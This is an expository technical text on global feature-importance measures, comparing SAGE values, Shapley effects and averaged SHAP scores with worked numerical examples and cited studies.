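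$$\phi_i(v_f) = \bigl[\beta_i^2 - (\beta_i - b_i)^2\bigr]\sigma_i^2 = b_i(2\beta_i - b_i)\,\sigma_i^2.$$

Suppose rents really fall by 50 euros per kilometre and distance has a variance of 4. A model with the right coefficient gives distance a SAGE value of 10,000. If the coefficient is −75 instead, the value drops to 7,500. At −100 it is 0, and at −120 it is −9,600, because the model's predictions would be more accurate without distance. A feature with no true effect gets $-b_i^2 \sigma_i^2$, so its score is negative if an overfitted model relies on it.

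Low scores can therefore reveal faults in the data. Covert and colleagues trained a model on records of a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign, then tested it on data in which they had changed the encoding of one column. When they added one to every month, the month's SAGE value fell far below its value on intact data. Recording call length in seconds or hours instead of minutes also visibly changed that feature's score. Estimates can also be slightly negative by chance when the true value is 0.

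### The closest additive fit

The SAGE values are also the coefficients of the additive function that fits $v_f$ best, provided that "best" has a particular meaning. They minimise

$$\sum_{0 < |S| < d} \mu(S) \Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i - v_f(S)\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

among all scores that sum to $v_f(D)$. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, explain where the condition on the sum comes from. The formula for $\mu$ divides by zero for the empty coalition and the full set, which amounts to giving them infinite weight, so the fit has to be exact for both.

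Ana and Ben's company illustrates this. Ana alone earns 40, Ben alone earns 10, and together they earn 80. The two single-player coalitions have equal weight, so we minimise $(\phi_A - 40)^2 + (\phi_B - 10)^2$ while keeping the sum at 80. The individual profits add up to 50, and splitting the remaining 30 equally minimises the squared errors. Ana therefore gets 55 and Ben gets 25, which are their Shapley values.

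With more players, the weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. For ten features, each coalition of one or nine features has a weight of 0.1, while each coalition of five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times less. The 252 coalitions of five have a total weight of only 0.36, compared with 1 for the ten coalitions of one. The fit may therefore be poorest for coalitions with about half of the features.

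Covert and colleagues concede that these weights may not be intuitive and justify them by the properties of the resulting scores. Other weights produce different scores. For example, weighting all coalitions equally, with no constraint on the sum, gives the Banzhaf value, which is the unweighted average of a feature's contributions over coalitions. Banzhaf values generally do not add up to the model's gain. The least-squares result is therefore another way of describing the Shapley value and gives no independent reason to prefer it.

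The quality of the fit depends on the data. In the worked example, the SAGE values reproduce $v_f$ exactly for every coalition that contains both or neither of $X_1$ and $X_2$, and overstate it by 1/18 for coalitions that contain only one of them. Covert and colleagues tested the fit on five real datasets. They trained new models on thousands of random subsets of the features and correlated each model's performance with the sum of its features' scores. For SAGE, the correlation was between 0.96 and 0.99 on three datasets with 12 to 20 features, 0.86 on breast cancer data with 50 genes, and 0.49 on images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels. Leave-one-out scores had correlations of only 0.26, −0.04 and −0.45 on three of the five datasets. However, the correlation for permutation importance was never more than about 0.003 below that for SAGE, so this test gives little reason to prefer either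 of those two.

### If the model is the best possible

With conditional removal and the usual losses, the restricted versions of the best possible model are themselves the best models on their features, so each term in the SAGE formula is a familiar statistical quantity. With cross-entropy, the restricted model's risk is

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y \mid X_S)] = H(Y \mid X_S),$$

the conditional entropy, which measures the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X_S$ is known. When feature $i$ joins, the risk falls by

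$$H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_i) = I(Y; X_i \mid X_S).$$

This is the conditional mutual information, or how much $X_i$ reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows $X_S$. The SAGE value is its average over all coalitions without $i$, with the same weights as before:

$$\phi_i(v_{f^*}) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \omega_S\, I(Y; X_i \mid X_S).$$

With squared error, the restricted model's risk is $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S)]$, the variance of the outcome that remains on average once $X_S$ is known. By the law of total variance, adding feature $i$ lowers it by

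$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S, X_i)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S, X_i] \,\big|\, X_S\bigr)\bigr].$$

The right-hand side measures how much the best prediction varies with $X_i$ when the features in $S$ are fixed. In the worked example, with $S = \{2\}$ and $i = 1$, the best prediction from both features is $X_1 X_2$. When $X_2$ is fixed at $x_2$, this prediction has variance $x_2^2/3$, which averages to 1/9 over the values of $X_2$.

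Neither quantity can be negative, so with the best possible model no feature has a negative SAGE value. A feature gets 0 only if it adds nothing to any coalition. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a feature that receives credit even though it adds nothing when it is included first or last. Let $Y = ZW + \text{noise}$, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal variables, and let $Q$ be a standard normal variable that is independent of $W$ and has correlation $\rho$ with $Z$. $Q$ explains nothing by itself, and it adds nothing once $Z$ and $W$ are known. But when only $W$ is known, $Q$ partly substitutes for $Z$ and explains a variance of $\rho^2$. That coalition has weight 1/6, so $Q$ gets $\rho^2/6$. For $\rho = 0.6$, the SAGE values of $Z$, $W$ and $Q$ are 0.38, 0.56 and 0.06. $Z$ and $W$ have the same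 role in the formula for $Y$, but $W$ scores higher because it has no substitute.

### If the model is poor

For any other model, these readings fail to the extent that its restricted versions fall short of the best predictions. Write $\mathcal{E}_S$ for the excess risk of $f_S$. The fall in risk when feature $i$ joins $S$ is then the fall for the best possible model plus

$$\mathcal{E}_S - \mathcal{E}_{S \cup \{i\}}.$$

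So if a feature's arrival tends to increase the excess risk, its score understates the information it carries. (The theorem about this in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* prints the difference with the opposite sign, which does not match the definitions there.)

Suppose an analyst fits a linear regression to plenty of data from the worked example. The product $X_1 X_2$ is uncorrelated with every feature, so the regression learns $f(x) = x_3$, and its SAGE values are 0, 0, 1/3 and 0. Together, $X_1$ and $X_2$ explain a quarter of the explainable variance, but they get the same value as the irrelevant $X_4$ because the model doesn't use them. The SAGE values of this model therefore don't measure how much information the features carry.

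Yasenov and Adams-Cohen observed the same failure in simulations. They generated data with ten features whose Shapley values under $v$, the universal predictive power, they could calculate, and checked how well the SAGE values of trained models recovered them. In one design, the outcome was a sum of products plus noise. Elastic net, a form of linear regression, recovered the relevant features badly, with an average F1 score of 0.36 (1 means that the top-ranked features were exactly the relevant ones). Two kinds of boosted trees and two tabular foundation models (pretrained models that use a table's labelled rows as context for their predictions) scored between about 0.92 and 0.96.

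However, a more accurate model does not necessarily produce more accurate SAGE values. In the same study, the foundation models predicted better on average than the boosted trees in every design, but their SAGE values were only about as close to the target. One possible reason is that SAGE values depend only on changes in excess risk. With squared error and conditional removal, a model that overestimates every rent by 100 euros has the same SAGE values as an otherwise identical model without the offset, because the offset adds 10,000 to the risk of every coalition, including the empty one. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen also warn against reading much into small differences, because they estimated SAGE from few cases.

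Researchers disagree about whether the linear regression's zeros are wrong. Covert and colleagues define SAGE values through $v_f$, so the zeros correctly describe a model that does not use $X_1$ and $X_2$. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, define the SAGE index through $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ and use the trained model to estimate it. Under that definition, the same zeros are estimation errors. The two estimands coincide for the best possible model, and Yasenov and Adams-Cohen note that with squared error and conditional removal, a trained model's SAGE values approach the second estimand as the model approaches $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$.

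### Changing the scale of a feature

SAGE values do not depend on a feature's units. More generally, suppose an analyst replaces $X_i$ with $Z_i = h(X_i)$, where $h$ is invertible, and the new model applies $h^{-1}$ to $Z_i$ before applying $f$. The new model then makes the same predictions as $f$. Knowing $Z_i$ is equivalent to knowing $X_i$, so every restricted model also makes the same predictions, and $v_f$ stays the same for every coalition. Covert and colleagues give the example of a model that uses gene counts or their logarithms.

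Unlike a SAGE value, a linear coefficient changes with the units of its feature. The rent model's coefficient for distance is −50 per kilometre but −0.05 per metre, while its SAGE value is 10,000 either way if the model is correct and the features are independent.

This invariance holds only if the model undoes the transformation. A new linear regression trained on the logarithm of floor area gives different predictions and, in general, different SAGE values. The invariance also applies only to transformations of the features. With squared error, expressing rents in cents multiplies every score by 10,000, and predicting the logarithm of the rent can change the ranking because it changes the loss.

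### Shapley effects

Shapley effects come from sensitivity analysis, which studies how uncertainty in the inputs of a function, such as an engineering simulation, affects its output. The payoff of a coalition $S$ is the output variance that its inputs explain, $w_f(S) = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S])$. This payoff does not use observed outcomes.

They are the special case of SAGE in which the target is the model's own output and the loss is squared error. Setting $Y = f(X)$ in the definition of predictive power, with conditional removal, gives

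$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)])^2\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - f_S(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathrm{Var}(f(X)) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(f(X) \mid X_S)],$$

which equals $w_f(S)$ by the law of total variance. Covert and Lee extend the idea to other losses, so that it also applies to classifiers, by measuring the loss between the restricted and the full prediction.

A common reason for using Shapley effects is that they sum to the total variance. Goda points out in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) that the classical main and total effects do not. An input's main effect is the variance it explains alone, and its total effect is the variance left unexplained without it. The model in the worked example is optimal, so these are the one-alone and leave-one-out rows of the table. They sum to 1/3 and 5/9, while the output variance is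 4/9. For independent inputs, the Shapley effects follow directly from a theorem of Owen's, restated by Owen and Prieur. The variance splits into a part for each input and each interaction, and each part is divided equally among the inputs involved. In the example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ each receive 1/18 from their interaction's 1/9.

Shapley effects equal the SAGE values for squared error when $f(X) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, but for other models the two generally differ. Readers cannot always tell from the name which one a study uses. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, defines a "conditional SAGE importance" whose loss is the squared difference between the full and the restricted prediction. This loss does not include the outcome, so the measure is a Shapley effect and cannot be negative, however badly the model predicts.

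An overfitted model shows how much this matters. Let $Y = X_1$, let $X_2$ be independent of $X_1$, and let both features have variance 1. Suppose the model learns $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. The Shapley effects are 1 and 1, because both features affect the output equally. The SAGE values are 1 and −1, because everything $X_2$ adds to the output is error. They sum to 0 because the model predicts no better than a constant.

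## What does averaging local attributions measure?

Mean absolute SHAP would also give the two features of that overfitted model equal scores, as long as they have the same distribution, because it too does not account for whether the features move the output in the right direction. The SHAP software shows this global ranking by default.

### Absolute values and squares

Let $\phi_i(x)$ be the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the case $x$. The two usual ways to turn these values into a global score are mean absolute SHAP and mean squared SHAP:

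$$\mathbb{E}\,|\phi_i(X)| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)^2].$$

An analyst estimates either one by computing SHAP values for a sample of cases and averaging. This requires the model and the features of the cases, but not their outcomes.

Mean absolute SHAP has the same units as the model's output, such as euros for the rent model, and probability or log-odds for a classifier, depending on which output the analyst explains. Mean squared SHAP has those units squared. Suppose half of the flats are 2 kilometres from the centre and half are 6, so the mean distance is 4 and the variance is 4. With a coefficient of −50 euros per kilometre, the SHAP value of distance is 100 for the near flats and −100 for the far ones, which gives a mean absolute SHAP of 100 euros and a mean squared SHAP of 10,000 squared euros. If the model's coefficient were −120, the mean absolute SHAP would rise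 to 240 euros, even though distance would then make the predictions worse.

The two averages can rank features differently, because squaring gives more weight to rare, large effects. Suppose one flat in a hundred has a roof terrace, which adds 500 euros to the predicted rent, while half of the flats have a balcony, which adds 40. If these features are independent of the others, the terrace has a SHAP value of 495 for the flats that have one and −5 for the rest, and the balcony has values of 20 and −20.

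| Score | Roof terrace | Balcony |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 9.9 | 20 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 2,475 | 400 |

*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) defines both averages for the best possible prediction, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, rather than for a trained model. Estimating these averages requires outcomes, because the analyst has to learn $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$ from them, but the averages still measure how far a feature moves a prediction.

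### Why not average the signed values?

The plain average of SHAP values is zero for every feature under conditional removal. Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, derive this from the law of total expectation. For every coalition $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}[f_S(X_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S]\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

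All restricted models therefore have the same average prediction, so adding a feature to a coalition changes the prediction by zero on average.

Under marginal removal, the restricted models can have different averages when features are correlated. Let $f(x) = x_1 x_2$, where both features have mean 0 and their covariance is 0.5. With neither feature, the prediction is $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2] = 0.5$. With one feature, it is 0, because the model multiplies that feature by the other's average. With both, it averages 0.5. Adding the first feature therefore lowers the average by 0.5, and adding the second raises it by 0.5. Each feature comes first in one of the two orders, so its SHAP value still averages to zero.

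For any model, SHAP values under marginal removal cancel when the analyst averages them over the same data that serve as background (the data that supply the missing features). *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that each such SHAP value is an average of simpler values, each of which compares the case $x$ with a single background row $x'$. Swapping $x$ and $x'$ reverses the sign of a simpler value. In a linear model, this value is $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$. In any other model, adding feature $i$ to a coalition after the swap reverses the change in output from adding $i$ to the complementary coalition before the swap, and the two coalitions have the same Shapley weight. The average includes every pair of rows in both orders, so the total is zero.

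The signed average can differ from zero if the missing features are drawn independently. In the example, the prediction with neither feature would then be 0 instead of 0.5, and each feature would average 0.25. The signed average can also differ from zero, and can be informative, if the explained cases are not the background cases. If the flats in one district lie 6 kilometres out on average and the background is the whole city, distance averages −100 euros in that district. By the efficiency property, the signed averages of all features sum to the district's average predicted rent minus the city's.

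### The model with an interaction

The model $f(x) = x_1x_2 + x_3$ has four independent features, each uniform on $[-1, 1]$. $X_3$ adds $x_3$ to the prediction in every coalition, so its SHAP value is $x_3$. $X_1$ adds $x_1x_2$ if $X_2$ is already present and nothing otherwise. $X_2$ comes before $X_1$ in half of the orders, so the SHAP value of $X_1$ is $x_1x_2/2$. $X_2$ gets the same value, and $X_4$ gets 0. In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) state the general rule that, for independent features, SHAP divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

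The average absolute value is 1/2 for $X_3$ and 1/4 for the product $X_1X_2$, and the average squares are the variances given earlier, 1/3 and 1/9. Halving the product halves its average absolute value and quarters its average square.

| Score | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $X_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Mean squared SHAP | 1/36 | 1/36 | 1/3 | 0 | 7/18 |
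| Shapley effect | 1/18 | 1/18 | 1/3 | 0 | 4/9 |

$X_3$'s score is 4 times $X_1$'s on the first row, 12 times on the second and 6 times on the third.

Only the Shapley effects sum to the output variance of 4/9. Mean squared SHAP falls short by 1/18, all of it from the interaction. $X_1$ contributes 0 in half of the orders and $x_1x_2$, whose mean square is 1/9, in the other half. Shapley effects square these contributions before averaging over the orders, which gives $(0 + 1/9)/2 = 1/18$. Mean squared SHAP averages before squaring, which gives $1/9 \times 1/4 = 1/36$. Averaging first never gives a larger result, so under conditional removal a feature's mean squared SHAP is never larger than its Shapley effect. With independent features, an interaction among $k$ features with variance $V$ adds only $V/k$ to the sum of the mean squared scores, so a two-way interaction loses half of its variance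 and a three-way interaction loses two thirds.

The sum of the mean absolute scores has no comparable meaning. In the example, the average distance between a prediction and the mean prediction is 5/9, but the scores sum to 3/4. The sum is never smaller than the average distance, and it is larger whenever positive and negative SHAP values partly cancel within a prediction. Kelen and colleagues object that the absolute average lacks a theoretical foundation, which makes it hard to reason about formally. They instead use the Shapley value of the squared error, whose average is equivalent to SAGE. Their criticism applies less to mean squared SHAP, which equals the Shapley effect whenever a model adds up separate effects of independent features.

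### What one number hides

An average cannot show whether a feature matters a little to everyone or a lot to a few. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues, in *Summarize with Caution*, examined this problem with two models. One used the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. The other used NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict a person's risk of dying. For both, they compared the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP with rankings by three other summaries of the same SHAP values:

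- the range, which is the largest value minus the smallest;
- the typical range, which is the 95th percentile minus the 5th;
- the frequency in the top three, which is the share of people for whom the feature has one of the three largest absolute values.

Age ranked first in both models by mean absolute SHAP, but the ranks of some other features changed a lot with the measure used. In the income model, capital loss rose from eighth place to second when Okeson and colleagues ranked features by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute SHAP, with a score of 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people, while weekly working hours scored 0.43 and were in the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range, so the red cell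 count probably had a large effect only for outliers.

Okeson and colleagues worry most about groups too small to affect an average, such as patients with a particular condition. Suppose 2% of patients have a diagnosis that adds 1 to the predicted log risk. If the diagnosis is independent of the other features, its SHAP value is 0.98 for those patients and −0.02 for everyone else, so its mean absolute SHAP value is only 0.04. The other summaries don't help much. The diagnosis can rank among the top three features for few patients outside the 2%, and its typical range is 0 because the 5th and 95th percentiles both fall among patients without it. Its full range is 1, but a single mistyped record can also produce a large range. Computing the scores by group solves the problem, since the mean absolute value is 0.98 among patients with the diagnosis, but it requires knowing which groups to examine.

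*Summarize with Caution* also includes interviews with seven developers, who first saw the standard ranking for one of the two models and then all four rankings. Most first described the model by its few top features and became less sure of that description after seeing the other rankings. Five used disagreements between rankings to find something to investigate. One of them, while exploring the ranking by frequency, noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, an implausible value that suggests missing or mistyped data. Several participants doubted that they would have time for four rankings in ordinary work. The study cannot show how common these reactions are, because it had only seven participants and all of them saw the standard ranking first.

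*What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) used SHAP values to analyse reward models, which learn from human preferences to score the output of language models. It also found the mean absolute SHAP value unsuitable for rarely active features, and added other summaries, including one based on each feature's rank within each case.

Taking absolute values also removes the direction of an effect. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have the highest mean absolute SHAP without any overall direction. Their construction covers the model $f(x) = x_1^2 + x_2$ with independent standard normal features. The mean absolute scores are 0.97 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$, but a linear fit to the model's output has a slope of 0 for $X_1$ and 1 for $X_2$. Large positive and large negative values of $X_1$ both raise the prediction. Kim and colleagues therefore propose reporting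 such slopes alongside the SHAP scores, with a measure of how well the linear fit reproduces the model.

### Averaging LIME scores and gradients

The same calculation can be applied to any local attribution. LIME, introduced in 2016, explains a prediction by sampling points around the case, running the model on them and fitting a simple model, usually a linear one, to the results. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, report that LIME's inventors averaged the absolute values of its scores to give a global view, and that van der Linden and colleagues proposed in 2019 doing the same with any local score.

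Averaging makes sense only if the local scores are on a common scale. SHAP values are, because for each case they sum to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. LIME scores have no fixed total, and their size depends on how widely LIME samples around the case and how well its simple model fits there. By default, the LIME software keeps only a fixed number of features per case and gives the others 0, so the average partly reflects how often a feature is selected.

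A gradient is the change in the output per unit of a feature, so it depends on the unit, as a linear coefficient does. In the rent model, distance ranks above area when measured in kilometres and below it when measured in metres. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's standard deviation removes this dependence. It does not help with decision trees, whose predictions are constant between splits and so have a gradient of 0 almost everywhere.

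Rescaling each explanation so that its absolute scores sum to 1 gives every case the same total, but it creates another distortion. Suppose one flat has SHAP values of 200 for area and −50 for distance, and another has 2 and −8. The mean absolute scores are 101 for area and 29 for distance. After rescaling, the first flat has shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and the second has 0.2 and 0.8, so both features average 0.5. The second flat now counts as much as the first, even though its prediction is nearly average and there is almost nothing to explain.

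### The case for averaging SHAP values

The method has the practical advantage of needing no labels, as Goldwasser and Hooker note. A hospital that predicts ten-year survival can compute mean absolute SHAP for this year's patients now, but it can't compute any score based on the loss until it knows the outcomes. The result is also easy to state, for example as "distance moves the predicted rent by 100 euros on average".

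Another advantage is that SHAP values computed for every case and feature serve several purposes. An analyst can use them to explain a single prediction, plot them against a feature's values, or average them over the cases to get a global score for each feature. In a beeswarm plot, each feature has a row of dots, one per case, placed by SHAP value and coloured by the feature's value. For the model $x_1x_2 + x_3$, the colours in the row for $X_3$ would run in order from low to high. In the row for $X_1$ they would be mixed, because a high $x_1$ raises the prediction when $x_2$ is positive and lowers it when $x_2$ is negative. The plot thus shows the direction and spread that the average hides. However, most of the developers Okeson and colleagues interviewed concentrated on the top of the ranking, even though they had such plots from the start.

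Some researchers report an averaged SHAP score and a loss-based score together. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses each score for what it estimates. Permutation importance measures how much accuracy on new data depends on each feature, and SHAP values show how far, and in which direction, a feature moves the prediction.

### How common is the practice?

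Recent authors agree that averaging SHAP values is standard, but they rely mostly on their own knowledge of the field. Whitehouse and colleagues call mean absolute and mean squared SHAP the two most common ways to make SHAP global. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) lists SHAP among the most widely used methods for explaining trained models. In a preliminary 2020 study by Okeson and colleagues, all ten developers said they used the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, but the researchers had recruited people with experience of such tools.

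*Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) is a typical application. It computes mean absolute SHAP on held-out data for three kinds of model and combines the results into one consensus ranking.

### Do different SHAP estimators agree?

Software packages estimate SHAP values in several ways, and estimates of the same quantity rank features similarly. KernelSHAP evaluates the model on many coalitions, while DeepSHAP uses the internal gradients of a neural network. Ferrere and colleagues applied both to the same networks on five datasets with 8 to 14 features. The rank correlations between the two sets of mean absolute scores, calculated from their published figures, are between 0.98 and 1. The sizes of the scores agree less well. On Californian house prices, latitude and longitude together received 52% of the total from KernelSHAP and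 75% from DeepSHAP, although the two rankings were identical.

But the estimators often estimate different quantities. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out that KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, the version for tree models, have different theoretical targets in the standard software package. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that changing the background data also changes the quantity being estimated.

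Kim and colleagues compared marginal with conditional removal for neural networks on five datasets. The top-five feature lists from the two methods shared between 52% and 70% of their features on average. Some of this overlap would be expected by chance. The Californian housing data have only eight features, so two random lists of five would share 62.5% on average, compared with the observed 68%. Part of the disagreement may be estimation error, because Kim and colleagues approximated the conditional distributions with normal distributions.

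High correlations between whole rankings can also hide disagreement about the top features. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared SHAP rankings of 47 features across six kinds of model. The rank correlations were between 0.83 and 0.98, largely because the models agreed that most features hardly matter. The top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity (shared features divided by all features on either list) of 0.44, or about three shared features. These differences come from the models rather than the SHAP estimators, since different models can rely on different features. Retraining one kind of neural network with new random seeds also changed the top-five lists, which had a similarity of 0.38, compared with 0.80 for boosted trees.

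## When do SAGE and averaged SHAP values disagree?

SAGE and mean absolute SHAP can rank features differently even when computed exactly for the same model and data. Both average local attributions, but SAGE averages signed attributions of the loss, while mean absolute SHAP averages the absolute values of attributions of the model's output.

### SAGE as an average of loss SHAP

Loss SHAP is the Shapley value of a feature for the loss on one labelled example $(x, y)$. The payoff of a coalition is the amount by which it reduces the loss on that example:

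$$v_{x,y}(S) = \ell(f_\varnothing, y) - \ell(f_S(x_S), y).$$

The average of this payoff over the data is the coalition's predictive power, $\mathbb{E}[v_{X,Y}(S)] = v_f(S)$. The Shapley weights $\omega_S$ are the same for every example, so the order of summing over coalitions and averaging over examples does not matter:

$$\phi_i(v_f) = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \omega_S\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[v_{X,Y}(S \cup \{i\}) - v_{X,Y}(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\phi_i(v_{X,Y})\bigr].$$

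The SAGE value of a feature is therefore its average loss SHAP value. This follows from the linearity of the Shapley value, because the SAGE game is an average of many games. The result holds for either removal method, as long as both scores use the same one, and Covert and colleagues state it for both methods.

The flat with 80 square metres, 5 kilometres from the centre, shows how loss SHAP differs from SHAP. With marginal removal, the rent model makes these predictions:

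| Features used | Prediction | Loss if the rent is 740 | Loss if the rent is 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 19,600 | 40,000 |
| Area | 800 | 3,600 | 160,000 |
| Distance | 550 | 36,100 | 22,500 |
| Both | 750 | 100 | 122,500 |

If the flat lets for 740 euros, area reduces the loss by 16,000 when it is added first and by 36,000 when it is added second, so its loss SHAP value is the average, 26,000. By the same calculation, distance gets −6,500. If the flat lets for 400 euros, area gets −110,000 and distance gets 27,500. The ordinary SHAP values are 200 for area and −50 for distance in both cases.

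For squared error and an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, a short formula connects the two attributions. With marginal removal, $f_S(x_S)$ is then the average prediction plus the SHAP values of the features in $S$. Adding feature $i$ reduces the loss by

$$\phi_i(x)\Bigl[2\Bigl(y - f_\varnothing - \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j(x)\Bigr) - \phi_i(x)\Bigr].$$

Every other feature comes before $i$ in half of the orders, so half of its SHAP value remains in the average, and the loss SHAP of feature $i$ is

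$$\phi_i(x)\,\bigl[(y - f_\varnothing) + (y - f(x))\bigr].$$

The bracket adds the error of the average prediction to the error of the full prediction. It is positive when the outcome is above the midpoint of the two predictions, which is 675 euros for this flat. At a rent of 740 euros, the bracket is $140 - 10 = 130$, so area gets $200 \times 130 = 26{,}000$ and distance gets $-50 \times 130 = -6{,}500$. Features that raised the prediction get positive credit when the rent is above 675 euros, and the signs reverse when it is below.

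If the features are also independent, averaging this formula over the data gives

$$\phi_i(v_f) = \mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)^2] + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(\phi_i(X),\, Y - f(X)\bigr).$$

The first term is mean squared SHAP. The second depends on how the model's errors vary with the feature's SHAP values. It is negative if the model exaggerates the feature's effect, positive if the model understates it, and 0 if the errors are unrelated to the feature. In such a model, SAGE can disagree with mean absolute SHAP because of the model's errors or because squaring gives large effects more weight than taking absolute values does.

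Jullum and Redelmeier (2022), in *Global model-agnostic explanation methods*, sort global scores by whether they measure a change in the loss, as SAGE does, or a change in the model's output, as mean absolute SHAP does. They also think that Covert and colleagues oversell their algorithm, because it essentially computes rough loss SHAP values for sampled cases. That description fits the fact that SAGE values are averages of loss SHAP values, although rough values are enough when only their average is needed.

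### A model with wrong coefficients

Errors alone can reverse a ranking. Take a linear model with independent standard normal features and squared loss. Let $b$ be a feature's true coefficient and $c$ its fitted coefficient. The SHAP value is $cX$, so the mean absolute SHAP is $|c|\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\,|c|$. With a variance of 1, the earlier SAGE formula for a wrong coefficient becomes

$$b^2 - (b - c)^2.$$

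The table shows four such features, with two other scores for comparison.

| True $b$ | Fitted $c$ | SAGE | Mean absolute SHAP | Shapley effect | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 2.39 | 9 | 6 |

If all four belong to one model, the feature with coefficient 3 has the highest mean absolute SHAP value and the lowest SAGE value. As $c$ grows from 0, both scores rise until $c$ reaches $b$. Beyond $b$, mean absolute SHAP keeps rising, while SAGE falls, reaches 0 at $c = 2b$ and then turns negative.

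The Shapley effect is $c^2$, so it ranks the features in the same order as mean absolute SHAP. The reversal here therefore comes from the outcomes, not from the absolute values.

Permutation importance uses the outcomes but still ranks the feature with the exaggerated coefficient first. Its value is $2bc$ because shuffling replaces the feature with noise, and a large coefficient turns that noise into large errors. SAGE instead compares the model with one that holds the feature at its average. Sarpong and Commey write the SAGE payoff as the loss of a prediction with replacement values filled in. An implementation that computes this loss for each random replacement and then averages the losses will return the values in the permutation column instead of the SAGE values.

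The disagreement also depends on whether the measures are computed on training data or new data. In a least-squares regression, the errors on the training data are exactly uncorrelated with every feature. If the features are also uncorrelated with one another, the SAGE values on the training data equal the mean squared SHAP values. The feature with $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$ would then have a SAGE value of about 0.25 on the training data and −0.25 on new data. Its mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.40 on both. SAGE can reveal this kind of overfitting only on data the model has not seen.

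### A perfect model with a reversed ranking

The rankings can also differ when the model makes no errors. Let $Y = 10X_1 + X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, $X_1$ is 1 with probability 0.01 and $X_2$ is 1 with probability 0.5. The model is $f = 10x_1 + x_2$.

The SHAP value of $X_1$ is $10(x_1 - 0.01)$, which is 9.9 in one case out of a hundred and −0.1 in the others. Its average absolute value is $0.01 \times 9.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.198$. The SHAP value of $X_2$ is always 0.5 or −0.5, so its average absolute value is 0.5. With squared loss and a model that makes no errors, the SAGE value is the variance of the feature's contribution, which is $100 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 = 0.99$ for $X_1$ and 0.25 for $X_2$.

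| Score | $X_1$ (rare, large effect) | $X_2$ (common, small effect) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.198 | 0.5 |
| SAGE, squared loss | 0.99 | 0.25 |

For a binary feature with effect $e$ and probability $p$, the mean absolute SHAP is $2|e|p(1-p)$ and the SAGE value is $e^2p(1-p)$. The SAGE value is $|e|/2$ times the mean absolute SHAP, so SAGE gives relatively more weight to features with larger effects. Mean squared SHAP would rank such features exactly as SAGE does. The two rankings differ in how they weigh one error of 10 against ten errors of 1, and neither reveals a fault in the model.

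### When the rankings agree

For an additive model with independent features and squared loss, SAGE and mean absolute SHAP values rank the features in the same order if the model's errors are uncorrelated with the SHAP values and the distributions of the features' SHAP values differ only in scale. With normal features and correct coefficients, for example, a feature's SAGE value is $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times the square of its mean absolute SHAP value, so a feature with twice the mean absolute SHAP value of another has four times its SAGE value.

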